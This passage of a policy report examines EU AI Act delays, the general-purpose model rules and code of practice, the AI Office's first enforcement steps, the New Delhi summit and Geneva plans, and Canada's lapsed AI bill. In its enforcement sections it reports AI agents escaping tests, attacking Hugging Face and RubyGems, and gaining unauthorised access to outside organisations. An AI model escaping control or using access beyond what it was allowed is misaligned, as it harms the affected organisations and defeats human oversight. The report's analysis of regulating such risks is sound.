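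Employers benefit from the delay too. The AI Act will require them to tell job applicants when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about those applicants. The Commission proposed linking this duty to the new timetable, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, and the final regulation postpones it along with the vendor's duties. Because the exemption covers users as well as vendors, a private employer could still be using the unchanged tool in 2029 without having to tell applicants under this rule. If the vendor intended the tool for public authorities, both the vendor and those authorities would have to comply by August 2030, even if the tool is unchanged.

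Some law does apply in October 2026. The AI Act has banned software that infers emotions in the workplace since February 2025, with narrow exceptions, so the tool should not score candidates on how nervous they look in a video. EU data protection and equality law also remain in force. But because of two separate EU changes, an applicant who suspects that the tool misjudged her has neither the documentation that the high-risk rules would have required from the vendor nor the court orders that the AI Liability Directive would have made available.

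### Late standards or deregulation?

The legislators justified the delay by citing three real problems: late standards, missing guidance and national authorities that governments had not set up in time. Governments should have named their authorities by August 2025, and the standardisation bodies had missed their original deadline that spring. According to iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*, the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were due in February 2026, but it was still consulting on the subject that summer and extended the deadline for comments to 23 July. Under the original timetable, the rules would have started to apply ten days after the consultation closed.

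According to slides on the digital package held by the Council of the European Union, there might also be too few approved bodies to certify AI systems. A shortage would affect medical devices and other products that need outside approval, but not most stand-alone systems, including hiring tools.

These problems made the original dates harder to meet, but not impossible. A company can comply with the AI Act without a harmonised standard, but it has to work out for itself what is sufficient and bears more legal risk. The legislators claimed only that the delays threatened the effective start of the rules and could raise costs too much to justify the original date. They also had alternatives. The AI Act allows the Commission to write its own technical specifications when standards are late, and regulators could have agreed to be lenient in the first year with companies that made an honest effort.

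Late standards also cannot explain the rest of the omnibus, including the weaker training duty, the lower fines for mid-sized firms and the special treatment of machinery. The merits of these changes did not depend on when the standards arrived. The changes came from the wider programme to reduce burdens on business.

The two politicians who led Parliament's work on the law disagreed about its purpose. In *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the final vote, Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and cutting red tape. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, said the aim was to provide legal certainty while "preserving the AI Act's architecture". Each described part of the law accurately. McNamara could point out that a vendor launching a new hiring tool in 2028 will face nearly the same requirements as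 under the original Act, whereas a determined deregulator would have wanted to cut more of them.

The standards were already late in July 2025, when the Commission ruled out a pause. More deadlines were missed before November, but political pressure also grew, and the Commission chose to change the law rather than use its other options. Most plausibly, legislators across most of the political spectrum accepted a delay because the standards were missing, while the push for competitiveness determined how the EU responded and what else went into the omnibus. If the standards are ready by late 2027 and the EU postpones the rules again, it will be much harder to attribute the delay to technical problems.

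The delay was also narrower than Kokalari's phrase about a pause button suggests. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the omnibus as a broad pause. The postponed rules concern what people use AI for. Legislators did not postpone the separate duties on companies that develop the most powerful models, and the AI Office's full enforcement role was still due to begin on 2 August 2026, as ComplexDiscovery reported.

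## The EU's rules for general-purpose models, which kept their dates

The Digital Omnibus on AI did not change the dates of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the part of the Act closest to the Bletchley agenda. Developers have had duties under these rules since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. In a speech in Dublin in October 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, named loss of control over models, biological weapons, cyberattacks and mass manipulation as risks the EU wants to prevent, according to ECO's *Bruxelas quer controlar riscos da IA sem perder terreno* (2026). The governments at Bletchley had worried about much the same risks.

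### Which models carry systemic risk

Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must write technical documentation, tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread across the EU through the many products that rely on one model.

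The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers inside a model) for every token, or piece of a word, in the training data. Two well-known models fall on either side of the line:

- OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens. That makes 6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹), or about 3.2 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold.
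- Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. That makes 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the threshold.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the computation threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may then argue that the model does not belong in the category despite crossing the threshold. The Commission can also add a model that needed less computation if its capabilities are comparable. This partly makes up for the weakness of a fixed threshold, but only if somebody notices the model. A scientific panel of 60 experts can alert the AI Office to such cases. The panel first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

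Developers who publish a model under an open licence can avoid some of the ordinary paperwork, but not the systemic-risk duties.

### What their providers must do

Article 55 of the AI Act gives providers of these models four further duties. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial tests, in which people deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce its systemic risks. They must document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

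Article 55 sets no risk threshold, so it does not specify when a developer has to hold a model back. The code of practice partly fills that gap.

### The code of practice

The AI Office organised the drafting of the code between September 2024 and July 2025. Independent experts chaired four working groups, and almost 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and public bodies could comment on successive drafts. Yoshua Bengio, who was also leading the international scientific assessment, chaired one of the groups working on safety. The experts missed the legal deadline of 2 May 2025 and published the code on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began.

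The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. In outline, a company that signs it agrees to the following procedure:

- It writes a framework for managing systemic risks and gives it to the AI Office.
- For each model, it examines at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It also looks for others.
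- It decides in advance how much risk is acceptable and explains why. If a model exceeds that level, it adds safeguards, or else restricts, withdraws or does not release the model.
- It sends the AI Office a report on the model before release and normally has independent outsiders evaluate it.
- After release, it monitors the model and reports serious incidents by fixed deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

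Companies therefore still choose their own limits, as they did under the Seoul commitments, and the EU has not produced the shared thresholds that ministers hoped for in 2024. But a regulator now receives the companies' reasoning and can challenge it.

The experts narrowed the compulsory part of the safety chapter during drafting. Early drafts required every signatory to examine the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the third draft, in March 2025, made this optional, and civil society groups objected. The experts kept the four risks closest to Bletchley's concerns compulsory. They also kept outside evaluation, though a company can skip it if its model is similar to one already known to be safe enough, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. Under the final text, companies need publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce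 systemic risk. The code's publication requirements are therefore weaker than those in the Seoul commitments.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, because it thought the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories, which the Commission published that August.

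A company cannot escape the law by refusing to sign the code. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. Refusal may still matter for outside evaluation, which Virkkunen calls an obligation under the AI Act in remarks published in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Act requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not require outsiders to do it. The firmer requirement for outside evaluation comes from the code, so a company that had not signed could dispute it.

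### Why the dates held

The Commission refused the pause that European executives requested in July 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule a month later. It did not propose postponing them in the omnibus it published that November, and Lewis Silkin's list of the final changes includes no delay to them.

The general-purpose rules kept their dates partly because they affect few companies. The AI Office sent its first safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. By contrast, the high-risk rules apply to every vendor of hiring or credit software, many of their customers and a large part of European manufacturing. A campaign to delay the general-purpose rules therefore had far fewer potential supporters. But the small number of companies would not have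 been enough to protect the rules, because several of them are rich and influential. Most are also American, so a Commission mainly worried about Washington would have had more reason to postpone these rules than those on hiring software.

The order of events probably mattered more. By November 2025 the general-purpose duties had been in force for over three months. Legislators could postpone the high-risk rules before most companies had to comply with them, but delaying the general-purpose duties would have meant suspending a law that companies were already following. Companies also had the code, which serves a similar purpose to the technical standards still missing for high-risk systems. The code was late but came out before the duties applied. Mistral joined the call for a pause in early July but signed the code soon afterwards, so it evidently found the terms acceptable.

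The AI Office may also have had its own interest in keeping the dates. It is part of the Commission, which drafted the omnibus, and its most important new powers were due in August 2026. CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* notes that the omnibus expanded those powers. An authority about to gain powers has little reason to ask for a delay. However, no public document shows that the AI Office influenced the decision, and the Commission could have kept the dates because it saw no technical reason to wait.

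The widely reported incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents escaped from tests, came too late to explain why the rules kept their dates. Parliament and the Council had both approved the omnibus by the end of June. The incidents would make postponing the rules much harder to defend now.

### The first requests for information

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models, require them to reduce risks and accept binding commitments from them, according to FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so two models from the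 same company can have different duties.

The AI Office began using these powers in late August. Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler represents providers and the 29th was a Saturday.

The AI Office sent one set of questions about safety, asking how companies protect their models, use independent evaluators and monitor models after release. It also sent guidance on how an outside evaluation should work, which could gradually raise the standard that companies have to meet. The other set was about copyright and went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions, but Virkkunen put that group at about 20, so 30 is probably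 the approximate total for both sets. The recipients included Chinese companies.

It is less clear how binding these first requests were, because the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information". Mondaq describes requests to providers of general-purpose models as legally binding, but says that under a parallel procedure for AI systems, a company may ignore a "simple" request, although the AI Office can fine it for a misleading answer. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that all the companies replied, so nobody has had to settle the question.

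The AI Office then focused on OpenAI and Anthropic. During the summer, more than 700 OpenAI agents had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

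Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation in October, which was probably too strong a word. On 9 November Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that her officials were still analysing the first replies, and she mentioned an investigation only as a possible next step. Three days earlier, the AI Office had sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which were in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. She said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She suspected that companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

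On 4 December Bloomberg reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would probably face EU investigations over the incidents, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026). No fine or restriction on a model had become public by then.

### Models that are still in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models when these incidents happened, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers Constantin cites argue that this puts the incidents outside the AI Office's authority. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no consensus. He told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the Act is product legislation, which relies on concepts such as placing something on the market. Those concepts are hard to apply to a model that nobody can buy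 but that has broken into a real company's systems.

The Commission told Soares that the systemic-risk duties apply for a much longer period, from the start of a model's large pre-training run, the main stage of its training, until its retirement. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could enforce the law from the testing phase if a provider's loss of control affected the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*.

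Four members of the European Parliament disagree, saying that current rules leave out research, testing and development. One of them, Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, also told Soares that the AI Office already has the legal powers it needs. That is hard to reconcile with their complaint unless he meant powers over models already on the EU market.

The Commission's view makes sense for a model that the company later sells in Europe, because a developer that waits until launch day can hardly assess and secure the model properly. The view is harder to defend for a model that is never sold there, and the threat to remove a model from the market is useless in that case. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports Virkkunen as saying that a company which calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.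 The summer's incidents showed that a model can do damage without being released as a product. Only a court can settle how far the exemption extends.

### Do the rules count for much without enforcement?

Keeping a date proves little if companies can ignore the duty without consequences. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, said requests for information were a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares writes that the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not file the report the AI Act required. The reporting duty had applied for nine months, but the Commission could not yet impose fines. It is unclear whether it could now punish an omission from before its powers began.

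According to Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, companies can also avoid consequences by saying that they have fixed the problem, or that they have shut the model down and now use a different one. He thinks regulators should spell out what safeguards they may require, such as cutting a model off from the internet until the company has dealt with the problem.

The AI Office may also be too small. It has about 125 staff, only slightly more than Britain's testing institute, although it must enforce a law as well as examine models. Benifei and Pandit both want it to have more technical experts. But more staff would not guarantee access to new models. The EU needed months to test Anthropic's Mythos after American export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. Britain had early access to the first Mythos model without any comparable law.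 The EU's strongest threat is to exclude a developer from its market, which gives it little leverage over one that has not yet released a model in Europe.

The Commission replies that the rules are working because they have already forced companies to hand over information. Regnier gave no details, so outsiders cannot check how useful the information was. But the power to demand it is a real change. When OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered too little, the AI Office could ask for more and threaten a fine for false answers. No British authority could do the same in 2025, when parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help it test models, so it does not have to rely entirely on what companies report. And four months is a short time to finish a first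 case against a large company.

The Commission is not fully confident in the existing law, though. In September 2026 a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safety, yet von der Leyen proposed talks with the leading developers on the pace of AI development, which the AI Act does not cover. Using its full powers would also harm the Commission politically, because most of the companies are American and earlier EU investigations have already angered the US government. So far the AI Office has asked questions, which all the companies were willing to answer. It has not yet had to impose a penalty that a company or the US government would resist.

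## The New Delhi summit of 2026 and the plans for Geneva

India hosted the fourth summit in the series, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026, about six months before the EU gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. It was the first of the summits held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The United States, Britain and China all endorsed its declaration, the first summit text all three had backed since Bletchley, but it did not mention the risks that had brought them together there.

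### What India wanted

India had co-chaired the Paris summit, which made it a natural next host. Abhishek Singh, who runs the government's IndiaAI Mission and helped organise the New Delhi summit, listed three goals for it in an article Transformer published the week before, *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*. The goals were for countries to discuss how to use AI to empower people and promote innovation, for India to present itself as "the service provider for AI for the whole world", and for poorer countries to get better access to computing power, datasets and algorithms.

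Indian officials talked most about access. *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026), an article in the government magazine New India Samachar, summed up the approach as "AI for All", based on equity, access and global cooperation. António Guterres had made a similar case in Paris. According to the United Nations text of his speech, he complained that most developing nations were "left out in the cold" while a few companies and countries raced ahead.

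India also had a commercial interest in access, because its large software industry would benefit from cheap models and from foreign customers for the services it builds on them. That interest does not make its argument about poorer countries insincere, but many of the countries it was speaking for are in a quite different position.

The organisers set up seven working groups, called "chakras", on skills, access to services, trustworthy systems, energy efficiency, science, shared AI resources, and economic growth. Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded the governance dialogue group AI Safety Connect, worried that so many subjects would dilute the work started at Bletchley. Singh rejected the criticism and called the agenda "wide and comprehensive".

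A group on "Safe and Trusted AI", led by Brazil and Japan, handled safety. Singh said that the safety of frontier models was still under discussion, a stronger assurance than the French organisers had given. He accepted that there were risks, citing Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as evidence. But he thought the conversation had "moved on from Bletchley Park" because in two years "the worst has not come true".

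Two years without a catastrophe is weak evidence that newer models are safe, because those models did not exist for most of that time. Transformer notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had warned a week earlier that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models. Five months after the summit, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### What the signatories agreed

About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*. Published signatory counts differ because some governments joined late. The declaration had 88 endorsements on 21 February, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 signatories: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund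 for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

Diplomats had finished almost all the drafting before the summit opened. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a version that EU governments received on 10 February, matches the final text of 19 February almost word for word. Anything leaders and company executives said about safety in New Delhi therefore had little effect on the wording.

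The signatories mostly "take note" of voluntary projects. These include:

- a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, on access to basic AI resources;
- a Global AI Impact Commons, through which countries can copy uses of AI that have worked elsewhere;
- a network of scientific institutions that would pool their AI research capabilities;
- guiding principles for retraining workers.

The New Delhi declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times in about 890 words. In Paris, governments had "noted" the Seoul commitments, and both critics and supporters of that summit agreed that this meant very little. By the same standard, India's own projects got weak support in New Delhi. In the declaration, no government promised computing power or money to another.

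The short passage closest to safety is headed "Secure and Trusted AI", although the working group's name began with "Safe". The drafters had made this change by 10 February. In the passage, governments agree that it is important to understand "potential security aspects" better, and they favour technical solutions, voluntary measures led by industry, and policies that enable innovation. They also recognise a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools, benchmarks and good practice. The collection could help a health ministry check a diagnostic tool before buying it, but it would be much less useful to a government deciding what to do about a model that can help someone make a biological weapon.

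The same working group had also planned a "global governance framework for AI", but few details were available beforehand. The declaration contains nothing by that name, only a voluntary guidance note that accompanies the Trusted AI Commons.

Singh also wanted frontier developers to promise to share data with governments on how people use their models, similar to what Anthropic already published, so that ministries could plan training for workers. He called this a "work in progress" a week before the summit, and the declaration does not mention it. Governments could use such data for labour policy, but not to judge whether a model is dangerous. The declaration also leaves out the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which had at least given companies a deadline before the Paris summit.

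As in Paris, the largest figures were for investment in the host country. Nolan's headline put the total at $200 billion, while NewsX reports that Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, claimed more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments. India therefore had good reason to be pleased with the summit, even though the poorer countries it spoke for got only voluntary projects.

### Why the United States and Britain signed this time

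The contents of the New Delhi statement help explain why the United States signed it. American officials had reportedly wanted the Paris statement to leave out existential risk, the environment and the UN. The New Delhi text mentions neither existential risk nor the UN, and its environmental passage is mostly about making AI more energy-efficient. It also lacks the Paris wording on gender equality and linguistic diversity. Everything in it was voluntary, so the Trump administration gave up nothing by endorsing it.

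Britain's decision to sign the New Delhi declaration is harder to reconcile with its refusal a year earlier to sign the Paris statement, which it had found inadequate on security and global governance. The New Delhi declaration has one vague sentence on security and no plan for global governance, so Britain would probably have refused again if it had applied the same test.

This time, unlike in Paris, the United States supported the text. This makes it more likely that the American position had influenced Britain in Paris, despite Downing Street's denial. But ministers may also have cared about relations with India, or been reluctant to stand aside twice from a summit series that Britain had started.

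The declaration also attracted new countries, including Russia, which had signed none of the earlier texts. Fifty-one of the 58 states on the official Paris list endorsed it, along with 39 others. The number from Latin America and the Caribbean rose from four to 13, and the number from Africa from seven to 12. India's claim to have widened participation is therefore well founded, although Nigeria, South Africa and the African Union Commission signed in Paris but are missing from the New Delhi list.

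### The summit texts compared

The table compares the main texts of the four summits. It uses the versions published by the UK government for Bletchley, the Australian government for Seoul, the Canadian Prime Minister's office for Paris and India's Ministry of External Affairs for New Delhi. Seoul has two rows because leaders and ministers agreed separate texts. The counts leave out titles, annexes and lists of signatories. They include plurals and compounds such as "risk-based", but not "cybersecurity".

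| Text | Words (approx.) | Signatories | "Risk" | "Safety" | "Security" | Loss of control named? | Main undertaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 1,135 | 28 countries, EU | 18 | 12 | 1 | Yes | Sustain cooperation on frontier risks |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | 680 | 10 countries, EU | 4 | 8 | 0 | No | Promote cooperation between safety institutes |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 1,770 | 27 countries, EU | 22 | 20 | 6 | Yes | Try to develop proposals for risk thresholds |
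| Paris, 2025 | 800 | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | 1 | 4 | 0 | No | Keep addressing risks to reliable information |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 890 | 90 countries, EU, one UN agency | 0 | 0 | 2 | No | Continue cooperating on AI's benefits |

None of these texts binds anyone legally. The last column gives the most relevant thing that governments said they would do.

The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety", as the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) has written. It does not contain "harm", "threat" or "misuse" either. CEPA also put the number of countries at 91, but that total includes organisations.

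The trend is much the same after adjusting for the length of the texts. "Risk" appears about 16 times per thousand words in the Bletchley text, 12 times in the Seoul ministers' statement, six times in the Seoul leaders' declaration and once in the Paris statement.

Such counts are good evidence of what governments chose to talk about, but not of how much they promised. The Bletchley signatories used "risk" 18 times without accepting any specific obligation. Counts can also mislead about interest in a subject. In Seoul, ministers dealt with risk at length the day after the leaders' text, which on its own might suggest that governments had lost much of their interest in risk within seven months of Bletchley. Some of the counted words also refer to something else. The only "security" in the Bletchley text is food security, and one "safety" from Seoul is part of "social safety nets".

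The counts do not explain why the language changed, but the change cannot have come only from adding countries that had never accepted language about catastrophic harm. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, all except Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Kenya, Indonesia, Brazil and India had all signed a text about catastrophic harm in 2023.

Some signatories continued to work on frontier risk outside the declaration. Britain, which endorsed it, was paying for a large testing institute, and members of the international network of institutes discussed evaluation methods shortly before the summit.

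### Access or frontier risk?

India's case starts from the fact that most countries will use AI long before they build a frontier model, if they ever do. They need affordable computing power, reliable internet connections and people with the right skills. Without these, they may suffer some of AI's harms, such as lost jobs, and get few of its benefits. EnterpriseAM, a business news outlet, read the declaration's emphasis on computing power as a roadmap for the Global South to build its own technology. In Millennium Post's *AI for All*, Vaishnaw claimed that everyone had accepted the goal of making AI available throughout society.

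This concern extends beyond the poorest countries. CEPA puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity below 5%. A European government could therefore see access as an urgent problem for its economy and still worry about frontier models.

There is also an argument for inclusion based on safety rather than economic growth. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, told Transformer that mainstream discussion of AI safety had not drawn enough on expertise and experience from the Global South. She and partner organisations planned to launch an AI safety research network in New Delhi to encourage such work. Countries are less likely to accept rules based on risks they had no part in assessing.

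The critics mostly accepted that these subjects matter but complained, as after Paris, that other forums already covered them. In their view, Bletchley and Seoul had offered a rarer chance for a fairly small group of governments to discuss frontier risk with the companies responsible for it. Lucia Velasco, who had helped write the two-track plan before Paris, asked what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss national security with a country nowhere near developing such systems. She argued that it would not make sense to talk with every government about a new model that had shown signs of "rogue behavior".

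The critics are right that the series had lost its original function, though some forums remained. The testing institutes and the International AI Safety Report continued, pairs of governments still cooperated, and Britain later proposed to take frontier safety to the G20. But no existing arrangement regularly brought the American and Chinese governments together with leading developers, as Bletchley had done once.

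Poorer countries also got little in exchange. A firm agreement on sharing computing power would have let supporters of the summit defend dropping frontier risk as a fair bargain, but governments did not reach one. One governance expert, whom Transformer does not name, thought the most important thing was for the series to continue, because governments would be grateful for an existing forum if something went badly wrong around 2029. This is a reasonable argument for holding summits, but a forum is easier to use in an emergency if its members have already discussed what they would do.

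### Geneva in 2027 and the Emirates in 2028

Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president, announced in New Delhi on 19 February that Switzerland would host the next summit, in Geneva. He also said Switzerland would work with the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). Researchers had recommended before the Paris summit that governments choose hosts two summits ahead, as they have now done. This gives the Swiss and Emirati organisers time to coordinate, although nothing obliges them to keep the same agenda.

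The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, an exhibition centre, back to back with AI for Good, an annual conference run by the UN's telecommunications agency, NDTV reports. In August 2026 the Swiss government announced the summit's motto, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities: using AI to drive innovation, well-being and social progress, and developing it reliably and responsibly, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*.

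The second priority, responsible development, could include frontier safety, such as how companies test and secure their most powerful models, but it could equally mean privacy or fair hiring software. Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, said the summit would build on New Delhi and also advance the discussions that began at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. Those discussions went in different directions, so his statement does little to clarify Geneva's focus. Switzerland signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, so it would have good grounds to ask what happened to the promised work on thresholds.

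Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who ran the European particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, is the Swiss government's delegate for the summit. She will help shape its strategy and content, recruit senior participants and suggest possible initiatives, according to PCtipp's *Fabiola Gianotti wird KI-Delegierte des Bunderates für Geneva AI Summit 2027*. Her experience leading an organisation with many member states could help if the Swiss want technical cooperation between governments that distrust one another.

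The core summit in Geneva should cost about 6 million Swiss francs, and the Swiss government wants private companies to pay part of this. To save money, it will not hold a meeting of heads of state and government, according to Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027*. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reports that Rösti was confident in September that the summit would succeed despite the small budget.

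The absence of leaders could hurt the summit, because their attention helped negotiators win commitments at earlier ones. It would not necessarily prevent progress, though, since in Seoul the ministers agreed more specific text on frontier risk than the leaders did. A meeting with fewer speeches might also leave more time for the follow-up that the French organisers neglected, if the Swiss put it on the programme.

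Private funding raises a different problem, since AI companies are among the likely sponsors of an AI summit. The government has barred sponsors from influencing the strategy, the official agenda or the political results. This protects the formal decisions, but it cannot entirely prevent organisers from being more polite to companies whose money they need.

The Emirates will bring different interests to the 2028 summit. Two Emirati organisations, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, signed the Seoul commitments for companies, but only G42 published a safety framework by the Paris deadline. The host will therefore have its own developers to protect or to hold to their promises. CEPA expects governments that can offer computing power, training and finance to shape future agendas, which would suit the Emirates, a wealthy country investing heavily in AI.

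### The United Nations as a successor

The UN now has two bodies that could take over parts of the summits' work. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments agreed to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Paris signatories reaffirmed both plans, while the New Delhi signatories mentioned neither.

More than 170 countries attended the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). Far fewer had attended the New Delhi summit. Rösti told the meeting that AI governance had to put people at the centre, and he wanted companies, researchers and civil society to take a real part alongside governments.

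The Dialogue suits the subjects that dominated in New Delhi. A country without AI companies can attend without an invitation from a host, and the UN can return to a topic at each meeting without waiting for each new host to take an interest in it. If the Dialogue becomes the main place to discuss access and development, the summits will have less reason to cover them, and a future host could return to a smaller meeting on frontier risk.

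The Dialogue is a much less promising place to address frontier risk. Velasco's question about incentives applies even more strongly to a meeting of 170 countries than to a summit of 90 signatories. A government that knows about a dangerous weakness in a new model will not want to describe it in front of its rivals. The United States is also unlikely to support the Dialogue, given its reported objection to any mention of the UN in the Paris text.

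The UN's scientific panel could eventually compete with the International AI Safety Report. Bengio's team has the advantage of two full editions and a clear focus on the most capable general-purpose systems, which the panel might lack if member states ask it to study every effect of AI. But both reports would rely on the same specialists, whose time is limited, and Britain may find it harder to justify funding the International AI Safety Report once the UN publishes a rival.

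## Canada, South Korea and Australia: changes with and without a new government

Canada, South Korea and Australia all signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Declaration, and in 2024 all three were working on their own AI laws. Canada then got a new prime minister from the same party. South Korea removed its president and elected his rival, while Australia re-elected its government.

### Canada's bill lapsed with its Parliament

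Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The act was part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten Canada's privacy law for businesses. Companies responsible for a "high-impact" AI system would have had to assess and reduce the risk of harm or biased results, keep records, publish a plain description of the system and tell the minister about serious problems. The minister could have ordered a company to stop using a system that created a serious risk of imminent harm. Companies that breached the main duties could have been fined up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher.

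The original bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, so legislators had to judge it without knowing which companies it would cover. Critics also disliked leaving enforcement to the innovation minister, whose job included promoting the industry. In November 2023 the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that listed classes of high-impact systems and added separate duties for general-purpose AI. The amendments would have brought the bill closer to the Bletchley agenda, though most of the bill would still have dealt with particular uses of AI.

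A House of Commons committee was still working on the privacy part of the bill when Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025. Parliament was prorogued the same day, which ended the session and stopped all unfinished government bills. The House could have voted to revive this one in the next session, but Mark Carney, who replaced Trudeau in March, removed that option by calling an election the day before members were due to return. Trudeau did not resign over AI, but the bill was vulnerable because it had spent two and a half years in Parliament without passing the House.

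The Liberals had written the bill and could have reintroduced it after winning the April 2025 election under Carney. Carney instead appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who said in June that Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation. His priorities were to expand Canadian AI companies, get more businesses to use AI, earn the public's trust and keep the technology under Canadian control. He said the government would re-examine the old bill, but he doubted that constraints would work while the United States and China had no interest in them. The November budget set aside about C$926 million over five years for public computing infrastructure. Solomon's new AI strategy, due by the end of 2025, was delayed until 2026.

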